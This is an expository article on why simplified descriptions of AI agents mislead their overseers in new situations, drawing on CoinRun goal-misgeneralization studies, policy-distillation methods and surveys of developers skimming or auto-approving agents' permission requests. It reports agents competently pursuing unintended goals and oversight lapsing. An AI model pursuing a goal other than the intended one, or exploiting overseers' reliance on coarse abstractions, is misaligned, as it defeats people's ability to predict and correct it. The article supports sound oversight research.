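# When simplified abstractions of an AI agent mislead overseers in novel situations

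## Why overseers rely on simplified descriptions of agents

An AI agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions over a series of steps, such as a program that plays a video game or a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands. An overseer is a person who must predict, approve, correct or stop an agent. Overseers rarely inspect every decision and instead work from a simplified description, which may be a few rules, a small diagram, a stated goal or a paragraph of text. Nobody could oversee a complicated agent without such a description, but one that works well in familiar situations can mislead badly in new ones.

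### The CoinRun agent

The standard illustration comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Touching an obstacle kills the character. A program generates each level from a random seed, so the supply of new levels is practically endless.

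In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (online 2021, conference proceedings 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In every training level, the coin lay next to a wall at the right-hand end. The agent became good at the game, and "it goes for the coin" would have described it well. The researchers then placed the coin at random reachable spots and ran the agent without further training. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

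"It goes right" and "it goes to the end wall" both fit the agent's behavior in both sets of levels, so the researchers made the wall permeable in another test to separate the two descriptions. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the same network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the case, and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. That is a fair account of the moved-coin levels, but a reader who took it for the agent's goal would wrongly expect the agent to stop at the permeable wall.

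The result has held up, with some complications. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced it in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. That rate is weak evidence that the agent was seeking the coin, since a crude program that only cycled through moves to the right collected it in 55.50% of levels because it was so often in the way. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and show it jumping endlessly against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues' agent also missed the coin slightly less often than they estimated a policy that ignores it would, so neither comparison quite rules out a weak effect of the coin.

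Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for that effect inside the agent. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, they let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever its choice of action was uncertain. It mostly did so at the right wall, after it had passed the coin. They also trained a separate program to decide when the expert should step in, using only the agent's internal representation of the screen. That program called for help on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. An equivalent program that received the raw picture called for help on 11.4% and 0% of steps, respectively. They take this to mean that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

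Changes to training can repair much of this. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used an adversary to find the maze layouts on which the agent fell furthest short. This made the agent more likely to learn the intended goal, though not in every case. All of these repairs require someone to suspect that the coin's position matters, and an overseer who has only seen coins on the right has no particular reason to suspect it.

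### The basic terms

A *state* is the situation an agent is in at one step. In the video game CoinRun, it includes the positions of the character, the enemies and the coin. A *policy* is the agent's actual mapping from states to actions, such as "jump" when an enemy is just ahead. For each state, a policy may specify a single action or give each possible action a probability (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

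An *abstraction* is a simplified description of an agent, such as "it goes for the coin." Its *fidelity* is the share of cases in which it correctly predicts what the agent does. A rule that correctly predicts the agent's next move on 95 of 100 screens has a fidelity of 95% on those screens. Fidelity is always measured on a particular set of cases. On the training levels, "it goes for the coin" and "it goes right" have about the same fidelity.

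Brown and Young (2026) measure how well one simplified description predicts behaviour in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, one object at a time, and then put each agent in mazes with two objects. The 24 objects made 276 possible pairs. Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices with one score per object, fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs. This is a good abstraction of a toy agent, and the set of cases it covers is stated. A more obvious abstraction, "it pursues whatever its last training rewarded", does worse than one might hope, because preferences from an earlier stage of training persisted through a later one.

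A case is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same range and mix of situations that the abstraction's makers worked from, and *out-of-distribution* if it does not. For the abstraction "it goes for the coin", a new level with the coin at the right is in-distribution, while a level with the coin in the middle is out-of-distribution. Every CoinRun level is new in the everyday sense and most are harmless, so newness is a poor guide to whether the abstraction will mislead overseers.

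A *mental model* is what the overseer believes about how the agent works. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, describes people as building such models from the explanations they receive and what they infer from use, and often ending up with something simpler than either. Someone who watches twenty CoinRun levels may come to believe, without being told, that the coin attracts the agent. *Simulatability* is how well a person can predict the agent with the help of an abstraction. It can be tested by pausing ten levels, asking the person which way the character will go next, and counting the correct answers. *Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of those ten answers and gets six right is badly calibrated, however good the abstraction was.

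### Why nobody reads the policy itself

When a problem is small enough, an overseer can inspect the agent's policy itself instead of a description of it, because the policy is a table with one row per state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) explains that large or continuous sets of states make it impossible to store the policy exactly, so developers approximate it, usually with a neural network.

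In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a CoinRun network whose input is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. Each number can take 256 values, so the number of possible images has more than 29,000 digits. Hardly any of those images could occur in the game, but the network trained for about two billion steps, and a person who looked at one step per second would need over sixty years to see them all.

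Reading the network directly is no easier, because its numbers are unlabelled. Hilton and colleagues found recognisable features mainly in one of the network's five convolutional layers (the layers that process the image), and they labelled these features by hand. Their labels included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one that ended in a question mark. The "coin" label is in some tension with Trinh and colleagues' finding, though the two teams examined different networks and different versions of the game.

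Even an accurate label may describe only part of what the network does. To check their label for the buzzsaw feature, Hilton and colleagues edited the network to remove its response to that feature. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, so the feature clearly mattered. When they instead left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the share rose to 32.20%. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the label did not cover.

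Agents built on language models produce a great deal of readable text, but overseers can't keep up with it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reasoning traces, plans, tool calls and exchanges between components arrive faster than anyone can review them, so people take shortcuts. They report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. The plan then becomes an abstraction of the agent, whether or not anyone has checked its accuracy.

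In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about the permission requests that agents send before acting, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. One interviewee said there was no way to go through all the requests.

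### Three different failures

When an agent surprises its overseer, the fault can lie with the agent, the abstraction, or the overseer's interpretation of the abstraction. These cases are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

An agent can perform badly even when an overseer has an accurate description of it and understands it perfectly. Hilton and colleagues' network failed about one level in 200. In one of these failures, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, drifted too far in mid-air to avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared.

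In the moved-coin levels the agent kept its skill and the abstraction was wrong. Reward alone is not enough to distinguish this from clumsiness, since an agent that skips the coin and an agent that falls into a pit both get no reward. Langosco and colleagues therefore propose a test based on the agent's whole path $\tau$. They compare $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, the probability of that path averaged over agents that pursue various goals, with $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, its probability averaged over "devices", which respond to inputs by fixed rules and have no goal. If reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average, the agent is competently pursuing some other goal, which they call goal misgeneralization.

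They tried the test on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that a goal-directed agent had produced the paths was 0.9999 for those that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 0.0674 for those that wandered at random when started from an unfamiliar square. The test works on a small grid, where one can list every possible goal. They acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and for most real agents, whether the behaviour is goal-directed remains a matter of judgement.

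An error in an overseer's abstraction can also look like incompetence in the agent. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that completely outplays its computer opponent at Pong, a table-tennis game. In ordinary play, the opponent's height on the screen follows the ball's almost exactly (a correlation of 99.6%), so an agent can rely on the opponent's position while appearing to watch the ball, which is the natural description of its play. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent could no longer return the ball. Someone who saw only this failure might think the agent had lost skill, but a more accurate description would have let an overseer predict it.

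The remaining possibility is that the overseer misreads a correct abstraction. For example, "it moves right" is true of the CoinRun agent, but an overseer who concludes that it will stop at the end wall has added something that isn't in the description. Milani and colleagues warn of a similar mistake, in which people assume causation when an explanation provides only a correlation.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed a related kind of misreading in *Looks Fine to Me*. In their study, 36 participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misinterpreted evidence of the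 defect that was in front of them. The parallel is imperfect because this evidence concerned the agent's work and was not a description of the agent, but having accurate information did not guarantee that participants formed an accurate belief.

The central question in overseeing agents through simplified descriptions is when an abstraction gives an overseer more confidence than it warrants. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents do, and 62.6% also expressed doubt about whether agents do what they claim. Doubt may lead an overseer to look again, but an overseer whose abstraction has matched every case so far has good reason to trust it in similar cases, and will tend to trust it just as much when the situation has changed.

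## How abstractions of an agent are made

Describing how an agent behaves requires examples of its behavior, and those examples limit what the description can get right. Five methods produce the main kinds of abstraction an overseer might receive: a graph, a decision tree or set of rules, a list of capabilities, a logical formula, and a passage of text. All five start from what the agent does in various states, not from the internal workings of its network.

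### Graphs of grouped states

An Abstract Policy Graph is a diagram in which each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability that the agent's next action takes it from one group to another. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) proposed the format and a program that draws it. The program needs the agent's policy, its value function (an estimate of the future reward to expect from each state), and a log of transitions (each a state, an action and the state that followed). Since the log may date from training, the program first removes every transition whose action differs from the one the current policy would take.

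Topin and Veloso tested the program on a simple manufacturing task. In a small version with four items, the agent must make item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Item 3 in turn requires item 4, and making an item uses up its ingredients. Item 2 is a distraction. An agent that starts with nothing does best to make item 4, then item 3, then item 4 again, and finally item 1. The agent loses one point for every step except the last, so the value of a state is −3 with no items, −2 with only item 4, −1 with only item 3, and 0 with both.

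The program sorts the logged states by the action the agent takes in them. Within each group, it then calculates how much each yes-or-no feature $f$ (here, whether the agent has a certain item) matters to the value:

$$I_f = (q_{f0} - q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$$

Here $q_{f0}$ and $q_{f1}$ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and $p_{f0}$ and $p_{f1}$ are those states' shares of the group. In the example, the agent makes item 4 whenever it lacks item 4. Half of the states in that group include item 3, which raises the average value from −3 to −1, so the importance of item 3 has a size of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Item 2 doesn't change the value, so its importance is zero.

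The program splits groups along their most important features until no feature's importance exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold below 1, the eight unfinished states in the example fall into four groups, and the description omits item 2. The program then counts transitions to label the arrows with probabilities. If 30 of the 100 logged transitions out of one group lead to another, the arrow between them gets a probability of 0.3.

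The graph leaves out every feature that the program did not split on, and it averages over any remaining differences within a group. It also uses value as a proxy for behavior. Topin and Veloso reason that states with similar values probably lead to similar outcomes, but two states can share an action and a value and still lead the agent to act differently later.

To predict several steps ahead, an overseer must also accept a simplifying Markov assumption, which is that the next group depends only on the current group and not on how the agent got there:

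$$P(b_{t+1} \mid b_t, b_{t-1}, \dots) = P(b_{t+1} \mid b_t)$$

where $b_t$ is the group the agent is in at step $t$. Suppose the threshold in the example were higher, so that all the states without item 4 stayed in one group. Once the agent has made item 4, it makes item 3 next if it started with nothing, and item 1 next if it already had item 3. Averaged over the group, each arrow gets a probability of 0.5. But an agent that has just made item 3 will always make item 4 and then item 1, while an overseer who follows the arrows would expect it to go back and make item 3 half the time.

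Topin and Veloso measured this kind of error in versions of the task with 32,768 states, using logs that covered half of the unfinished states. The graph's predictions were consistently correct when nothing was random. When ingredients sometimes survived by chance, accuracy declined gradually as the predictions reached further ahead. The program also correctly identified the features that matter in a given state more than 93% of the time with a log that covered 10% of the states, and 98.7% of the time with one that covered 80%.

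These are good results for a very regular domain, where the researchers calculated each policy exactly instead of training a network. They acknowledge that the arrow probabilities hold for a single action from a sampled state, but "not for arbitrary states". Placing a new state in the graph also requires querying the policy, because the groups depend partly on the action the agent would choose.

### Decision trees and rules

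A decision tree is a flowchart of tests, such as "is the nearest enemy within two squares?", in which each path ends in an action. To make one from an agent, researchers use *policy distillation*, in which they train a simpler model to copy the agent's choices. The training data is a set of states, each paired with the action the agent chooses in that state.

Copying from a log of the agent's own runs has a known weakness. The tree makes a small mistake and arrives in a state the agent would not have reached, where it has no example to follow, so it makes further mistakes. An algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") deals with this by adding the tree's own states to the data:

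1. Run the agent, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up what the original policy would do in those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Fit a new tree to all the data, and return to step 2.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use this loop and write its aim as

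$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s^*,a^* \sim \pi^*}\big[\mathcal{L}(s^*, a^*, \pi)\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $\Pi$ is the set of trees allowed, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty when a tree $\pi$ does not choose the agent's action $a^*$ in state $s^*$. If the penalty is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, the expected loss is simply one minus the tree's fidelity. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the states in the data, so a tree pays no penalty for being wrong about a state that never comes up.

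The best-known early method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018 to produce decision trees that engineers could formally verify. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) point out that VIPER's trees are large because they test one feature at a time, and that VIPER works only for agents that estimate the value of each action. Their method can test a weighted sum of features, $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} \le b$. For a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, one such test could combine the car's position and velocity. Each branch ends in a linear formula for the action, such as how hard to accelerate, and the method then merges neighboring branches into a short list of rules.

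Lopez-Miguel and colleagues are also unusually explicit about where their data come from. They run the agent, cluster the visited states so that common situations do not dominate, and then query the policy at points near the cluster centers. They chose not to sample at random from all possible states because this scales poorly as the number of features grows, and because they prefer the regions that matter for the task. Their rules give an action for every possible state, but are based on data from the states the agent usually visits and others nearby.

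#### Size against fidelity

A tree has to be small for a person to read it, and small trees tend to be less accurate. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) show this tradeoff in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They distilled the policies of simulated drones that cooperate to capture targets on a grid, fitting each tree to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes without using the DAgger loop. On separate test cases, trees with a maximum depth of 10 had a fidelity of 91.2%, which rose to 95.4% at depth 12 and 97.9% at depth 15. A tree of depth 15 has about 1,800 internal nodes, each with its own test. A tree of depth 20 has about 4,200, but its fidelity is only 0.4 percentage points higher.

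People won't read through 1,800 tests, but Farooq and Iqbal mainly wanted trees that a program could check. For human auditors, they suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. These are short enough to read, but they cover only part of the drone's behavior, and the 97.9% figure applies to the full tree.

The features a tree can use matter as much as its size. When Farooq and Iqbal gave the tree only the 14 numbers that each drone observes, fidelity at depth 15 was 78.2%. The rest of the improvement came from features they designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within communication range.

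Other researchers put readability first. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) limits its tree to a depth of 7 as a compromise between complexity and readability. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) describes a tree with 100 leaves (end points), distilled from an agent that reconfigures a power grid. The tree matched the agent's first choice in 78.3% of test states, and agreement within the top three choices was 99.9%. A larger model, a collection of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total, matched the first choice only 63.3% of the time.

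#### What a fidelity figure leaves out

Fidelity usually counts single steps, while an overseer often cares about a whole episode. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound that links the two. If the tree disagrees with the network on a share $\varepsilon$ of steps, and an episode lasts $H$ steps, then the network's probability $p$ of a bad event satisfies

$$p \le \hat{p} + H\varepsilon$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability for the tree. With $\varepsilon = 0.021$ and $H = 200$, the second term is 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound is useless here, as they acknowledge.

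They therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes to compare them with the tree. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of the networks' episodes, close to the tree's 0.3%, but the networks captured all three targets in 48.2% of episodes, against 43.8% for the tree. Of the disagreements between the tree and the networks, 68% were in crowded areas and only 7% were in states close to a collision. A tree with the same fidelity would have been a worse guide to the networks' safety if its errors had clustered around near misses.

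Fidelity is also separate from task performance. In Qian and Zhao's *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2026), a logistic regression (a formula that gives each action a probability) matched a Ms. Pac-Man agent's actions in 82.9% of states but played badly. A tree distilled from a Road Runner agent matched it in only 54.7% of states but slightly outscored it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a tree landed a simulated spacecraft much better than the original network did. Such a tree may be worth using in place of the agent, but it cannot accurately describe how the agent lands.

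A neat diagram may also rest on little data, as Qian and Zhao's method shows. They recorded 1,000 episodes of Ms. Pac-Man, compressed each screen into 16 numbers, and calculated how much each number contributed to the agent's choice. They sorted the results into nine clusters, one for each action, and for each of the 36 pairs of clusters they picked a state about equally close to both centers. They built the decision trees from those 36 states alone. The trees are easy to follow but hard to interpret. One begins by testing whether "Feature 12" is at most 14,173.283, and nobody knows what Feature 12 represents in the game.

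A log can also be too uniform to support a useful description of the agent. *ReShap* (2026) omits one logistic regression for each of two Atari games because the agent took fewer than two distinct actions in the collected data. A description saying only that the agent always does the same thing would have 100% fidelity on that data.

### Capability descriptions

Trees and graphs describe what an agent will do next, but an overseer may also want to know what it can accomplish. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) built a program that finds this out by giving the agent tasks, without examining its internals. The program needs the agent, a simulator in which the agent can try things, and a vocabulary of terms the user understands, such as "alive" and "next to", each with an exact definition in the simulator.

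One example is a game in the style of *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, must defeat a monster called Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. The program gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a target state, and records the states the agent passes through. It then translates every state into the user's vocabulary. Many keystrokes change nothing that the vocabulary can express, so the program drops the repeated states. Each remaining change becomes a candidate capability. The program also replaces particular objects with variables, which turns an event at one cell of the grid into a statement about any cell.

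The effects of a capability are whatever became true or false. Its preconditions are harder to find, because a log records everything that was true at the time but not which of those things were necessary. For each term, there are three hypotheses: it must be true, it must be false, or it doesn't matter. The program looks for a test in which two of these hypotheses predict different results, and has the agent attempt it. For example, the program can start the agent next to a living Ganon and set the same scene without him as the target. If the agent succeeds, the program can reject the hypothesis that Ganon must already be dead.

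The finished description of "defeat Ganon" is as follows:

- Preconditions: the player is at one cell, the monster is at another, the monster is alive, and the two are next to each other.
- Effects: the monster is no longer alive or in its cell, that cell is now empty, and the player is no longer next to the monster.

This leaves out the keystrokes and anything the vocabulary has no word for. Link has to face Ganon for the attack key to work, but no term describes which way he is facing. The description is still correct because the agent can turn around first. Verma and colleagues formalize this as a condition called local connectivity, which requires that the agent can get from any state to any other state that has the same description in the user's vocabulary. They also assume that actions have no random effects, the agent can observe everything, and the vocabulary is rich enough to express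 the capabilities.

Under these conditions, they prove that the agent can carry out every capability on the list, and that the program will eventually find every capability the vocabulary can express if it has an unlimited supply of random runs in which each capability has some chance of appearing. In their experiments, the initial log came from the solution to one randomly generated game for each type and size of grid. The agents were hand-written policies and search programs, not trained networks.

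A capability description also differs from the others because it states what an agent can do. The claim that an agent can defeat Ganon when next to him can be correct even if the agent usually walks past him, so fidelity is not a natural measure of such a description's accuracy.

### Temporal-logic formulas

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) contains a short example about a robot:

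$$\Diamond_{[0,5]}\,\mu_{\text{goal}} \;\wedge\; \Box_{[0,5]}\,\mu_{\text{safe}}$$

The diamond means "at some time", and its subscript limits that time to the first five seconds. The term $\mu_{\text{goal}}$ is true when the robot is at the goal. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", the square means "at every time", and $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ is true when the robot is in a safe area. Together, they mean that the robot must reach the goal within five seconds and stay in the safe area throughout that time. The formula doesn't specify the robot's route, and it allows the robot to leave the goal immediately after reaching it or to enter a dangerous area after the five seconds are up.

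Many formulas use letters in place of the shapes, with F for "eventually" (the diamond) and G for "always" (the square). *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains several common patterns. "X a" means that a is true at the next step, and "FG a" means that from some point onward a is always true. "!a U b" means that a stays false until b becomes true. With "door open" for a and "has key" for b, this means that the door stays closed until the agent has the key. The formula also requires that the agent eventually gets the key, which is easy to miss.

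Some formulas add a probability. Farooq and Iqbal use

$$P_{\le 0.01}[\Diamond\,\text{collision}]$$

to mean that the probability of any collision during an episode is at most 1%. This is a requirement, and they checked whether the distilled trees met it. The trees met 16 of their 18 requirements. One that they failed was $P_{\ge 0.50}[\Diamond_{\le 200}\,\text{all captured}]$, which means that the drones have at least an even chance of capturing every target within 200 steps. The robot formula above is an objective for training. Nothing in the notation distinguishes a goal that someone set for an agent from an accurate description of its behavior, so an overseer who receives a formula needs to know which it is.

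Other researchers do learn formulas as descriptions. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) turns records of behavior into sequences of yes-or-no features and infers formulas that describe the agent's strategy. A typical formula might be G(C → F A), which means "whenever condition C holds, the agent will eventually do A". The paper uses temporal logic because its formulas translate into short sentences, combine into larger strategies, and carry over to different environments. A formula is easy to apply to a new environment because it mentions only a few features, but this is no evidence that the agent will still behave as the formula describes there.

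*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) presents a method that searches for a formula separating desirable strategies from undesirable ones. The formula can be very short because it describes only how the strategies differ. An overseer could use it to tell a good version of an agent from a bad one, but should not treat it as a full account of either, because it omits whatever they have in common.

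### Text summaries

Text is the easiest form of abstraction to read, and a language model can now write it. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) applied SySLLM, a method that works this way, to seven agents in small grid worlds. In one of them, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door within 70 steps.

In the first step, captioning, a program with fixed rules turns each observation into a sentence about which objects are visible and where, and each action into a phrase such as "turn left". Admoni and colleagues ran each agent for 50 episodes and logged the episode and step numbers, the two captions, and the reward so far. Details that the captioning rules ignore are lost, and no later step can recover them.

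They then gave the log and a description of the environment to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, and asked it for recurring patterns, responses to obstacles, measures of efficiency and inconsistencies. They also asked it to work out the agent's field of vision and to write for readers without a technical background.

A language model may write a different summary each time, so the researchers generated ten for each agent and chose one automatically. They converted each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and selected the summary fifth closest to the average of the ten. They reasoned that the summaries nearest the average tend to be too general, while those furthest away dwell on details of particular situations. This procedure selects a typical summary without checking any of them against the log, so an error that appears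 in most of the ten will probably remain.

The full example that they publish contains two such errors. It describes an agent that goes to the key, picks it up and then heads for the door, usually in 15 to 25 steps, which fits the agent's average of 20.25. But it opens by referring to 70 episodes when the log contained 50, probably because the prompt gave a limit of 70 steps per episode. The more serious error is the conclusion that the agent has "a limited perception range" and must move closer to distant objects to detect them. This agent could see every cell within 180 degrees in front of it, and the researchers had trained a separate agent with a narrow view for comparison. Both mistakes are worded as confidently as the correct statements, so a reader without the log could not tell which statements were wrong.

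Admoni and colleagues checked the summaries with six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. The students watched about two minutes of video of each agent and then judged whether the points in its summary were correct. The average score was fairly good, at 0.819 out of 1 with half credit for partial matches, and participants in a separate user study preferred the summaries to video highlights. However, two minutes of ordinary play is a weak test of statements about rare situations.

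Zhang and colleagues use a language model more narrowly. They follow the tests in the distilled tree that lead to the agent's action in one state, and give the model only that path to put into words. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, an engineer robot may head east either to explore or to clear rubble. If the path contains only tests for unexplored rooms, the model can infer that the robot is exploring. They found that this produced significantly fewer false statements than giving the model samples of the agent's states and actions. However, the explanation will still repeat any mistake the tree makes about the agent.

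### Assumptions about situations outside the sample

All of these methods generalize beyond the recorded cases, since a description limited to those cases would be useless for prediction. They differ in how they generalize.

| Method | Situations that supply the data | What it assumes about situations it never sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract Policy Graph | Logged transitions, often from training, that match the current policy | A new state with the same action and the same key features as a group leads onward with that group's average probabilities |
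| Decision tree or rules | States the agent visits; with DAgger, also states the tree reaches; in ORCAID, also points near visited states | The agent acts the same way in every state that passes the same tests, however far that state is from the data (in ORCAID, the same linear formula applies) |
| Capability description | Runs on random tasks, followed by targeted queries in a simulator | The capability works for any objects and places that meet the preconditions, and details outside the vocabulary never prevent it |
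| Temporal-logic formula learned from behavior | Recorded runs, or a set of strategies to compare | The pattern continues to hold in new runs, including those that begin differently |
| Temporal-logic formula checked on a distilled tree | A model of the tree's behavior from randomly placed starting positions | The tree stands in for the agent, and new episodes start from the same mix of positions; Farooq and Iqbal explicitly exclude clustered or adversarial starts |
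| SySLLM text summary | 50 captioned episodes per agent | No stated assumption; the language model writes patterns from the log as general habits of the agent |

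## Why an abstraction that fits familiar cases can fail in new ones

Every abstraction treats some different situations as if they were the same. This causes no error only if the differences between those situations don't affect what the overseer is trying to predict. Few useful abstractions meet that condition, and how badly the rest mislead an overseer depends on which situations come up.

### When a grouping loses nothing

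Suppose an abstraction sorts an agent's states into groups. The grouping loses nothing if, for any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same group,

$$\pi(s) = \pi(s') \quad \text{and} \quad P(b' \mid s) = P(b' \mid s') \ \text{ for every group } b'$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $P(b' \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent's action in state $s$ takes it into group $b'$. In words, all the states in a group get the same action and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. An overseer who knows only the current group can then predict the next action, and the chance of each next group, as well as someone who knows the exact state. The same holds one step later, and at every step after that.

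In Topin and Veloso's manufacturing task, a grouping that ignores item 2 meets the condition, but one that combines all states without item 4 does not, because the same action leads to different groups depending on whether the agent already has item 3.

The condition applies to every state in a group, including states nobody has logged. Proving it from a log would therefore require a log of every state, although a single pair of logged states can disprove it. The condition also depends on the agent's environment. If a floor becomes slippery, the same action may lead to a different state, and a prediction several steps ahead can fail even though the agent's policy hasn't changed.

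Most abstractions group together states that the agent treats somewhat differently, and describe what it usually does in each group. That description depends on the mix of states in the data.

### A warehouse robot

The following example is invented. A robot carries goods around a warehouse, and its overseers summarize it as "stops for obstacles." On dry floors, the summary correctly predicts what the robot does in 99% of its encounters with an obstacle. On wet floors the summary is right only 40% of the time, because the robot usually steers around the obstacle instead of braking. If a share $w$ of encounters happen on wet floors, the summary's fidelity is

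$$0.99\,(1 - w) + 0.40\,w$$

This comes to 97.8% when 2% of floors are wet and 69.5% when 50% are wet, although the robot and the summary are the same in both cases.

The weakness is hard to see when only 2% of encounters take place on wet floors. In 1,000 encounters, about 980 take place on dry floors and produce 10 errors, while the other 20 take place on wet floors and produce 12. Wet floors therefore account for more than half of the errors. Anyone who sorted the errors by floor condition would notice this at once, but if the log doesn't record floor condition, the errors look random.

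Leaving out the floor also makes sense for a program designed to produce short descriptions. Adding the exception "but does not stop on wet floors," which would be right in 60% of wet encounters, would raise fidelity from 97.8% to 98.2%. Most people would give up a gain that small for a description that is easier to read. If 50% of encounters were on wet floors, the same exception would raise fidelity by 10 percentage points.

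Topin and Veloso's formula for the importance of a feature includes the factor $\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$, which shrinks as the feature becomes rarer. The factor is 0.5 for a feature present in half of the states, 0.14 for one present in 2%, and zero for one that never appears, even if that feature would greatly change the agent's behavior.

Small errors also add up over a sequence of predictions. If errors are independent, a fidelity of 97.8% per step gives about a 64% chance that 20 predictions in a row are correct. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because wet floors tend to occur together. The table compares wet patches scattered at random with routes that are wet or dry all the way.

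| Share of wet floors | Fidelity per step | 20 correct predictions, scattered wet patches | 20 correct predictions, routes all wet or all dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 82% | 82% |
| 2% | 97.8% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 69.5% | 0.07% | 41% |
| 100% | 40% | about 1 in 90 million | about 1 in 90 million |

The better-looking result in the last column averages over dry and wet routes. The overseer can follow the robot's behavior from start to finish on about four in five dry routes but on almost no wet ones, a difference that the per-step figure of 97.8% does not show.

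### A limit on the damage, and where it stops helping

Even without knowing where an abstraction fails, an overseer can sometimes limit how much worse it will get. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of situation $s$ under the old conditions and $q(s)$ its probability under the new ones. Then

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |q(s) - p(s)|$$

The last term is the *total variation distance* between the two sets of conditions. It measures how much probability has to move to turn one mix of situations into the other, and ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes that share no situations.

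The bound holds because an abstraction's overall error is the average of its error in each situation, weighted by how often each situation occurs. When those frequencies change, the error rises most if all the shifted probability goes from situations where the abstraction is always right to situations where it is always wrong. The error then rises by exactly the amount of probability that shifted.

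For the robot, increasing the share of wet floors from 2% to 50% moves 0.48 of the probability from dry to wet. The bound is therefore 0.022 + 0.48, or about 0.50, while the actual error is 0.305. The bound is higher because the summary is wrong in only 60% of wet encounters and is already wrong in 1% of dry ones. An overseer who knew only the bound would learn little from it, since it guarantees only that the summary is right at least about half the time.

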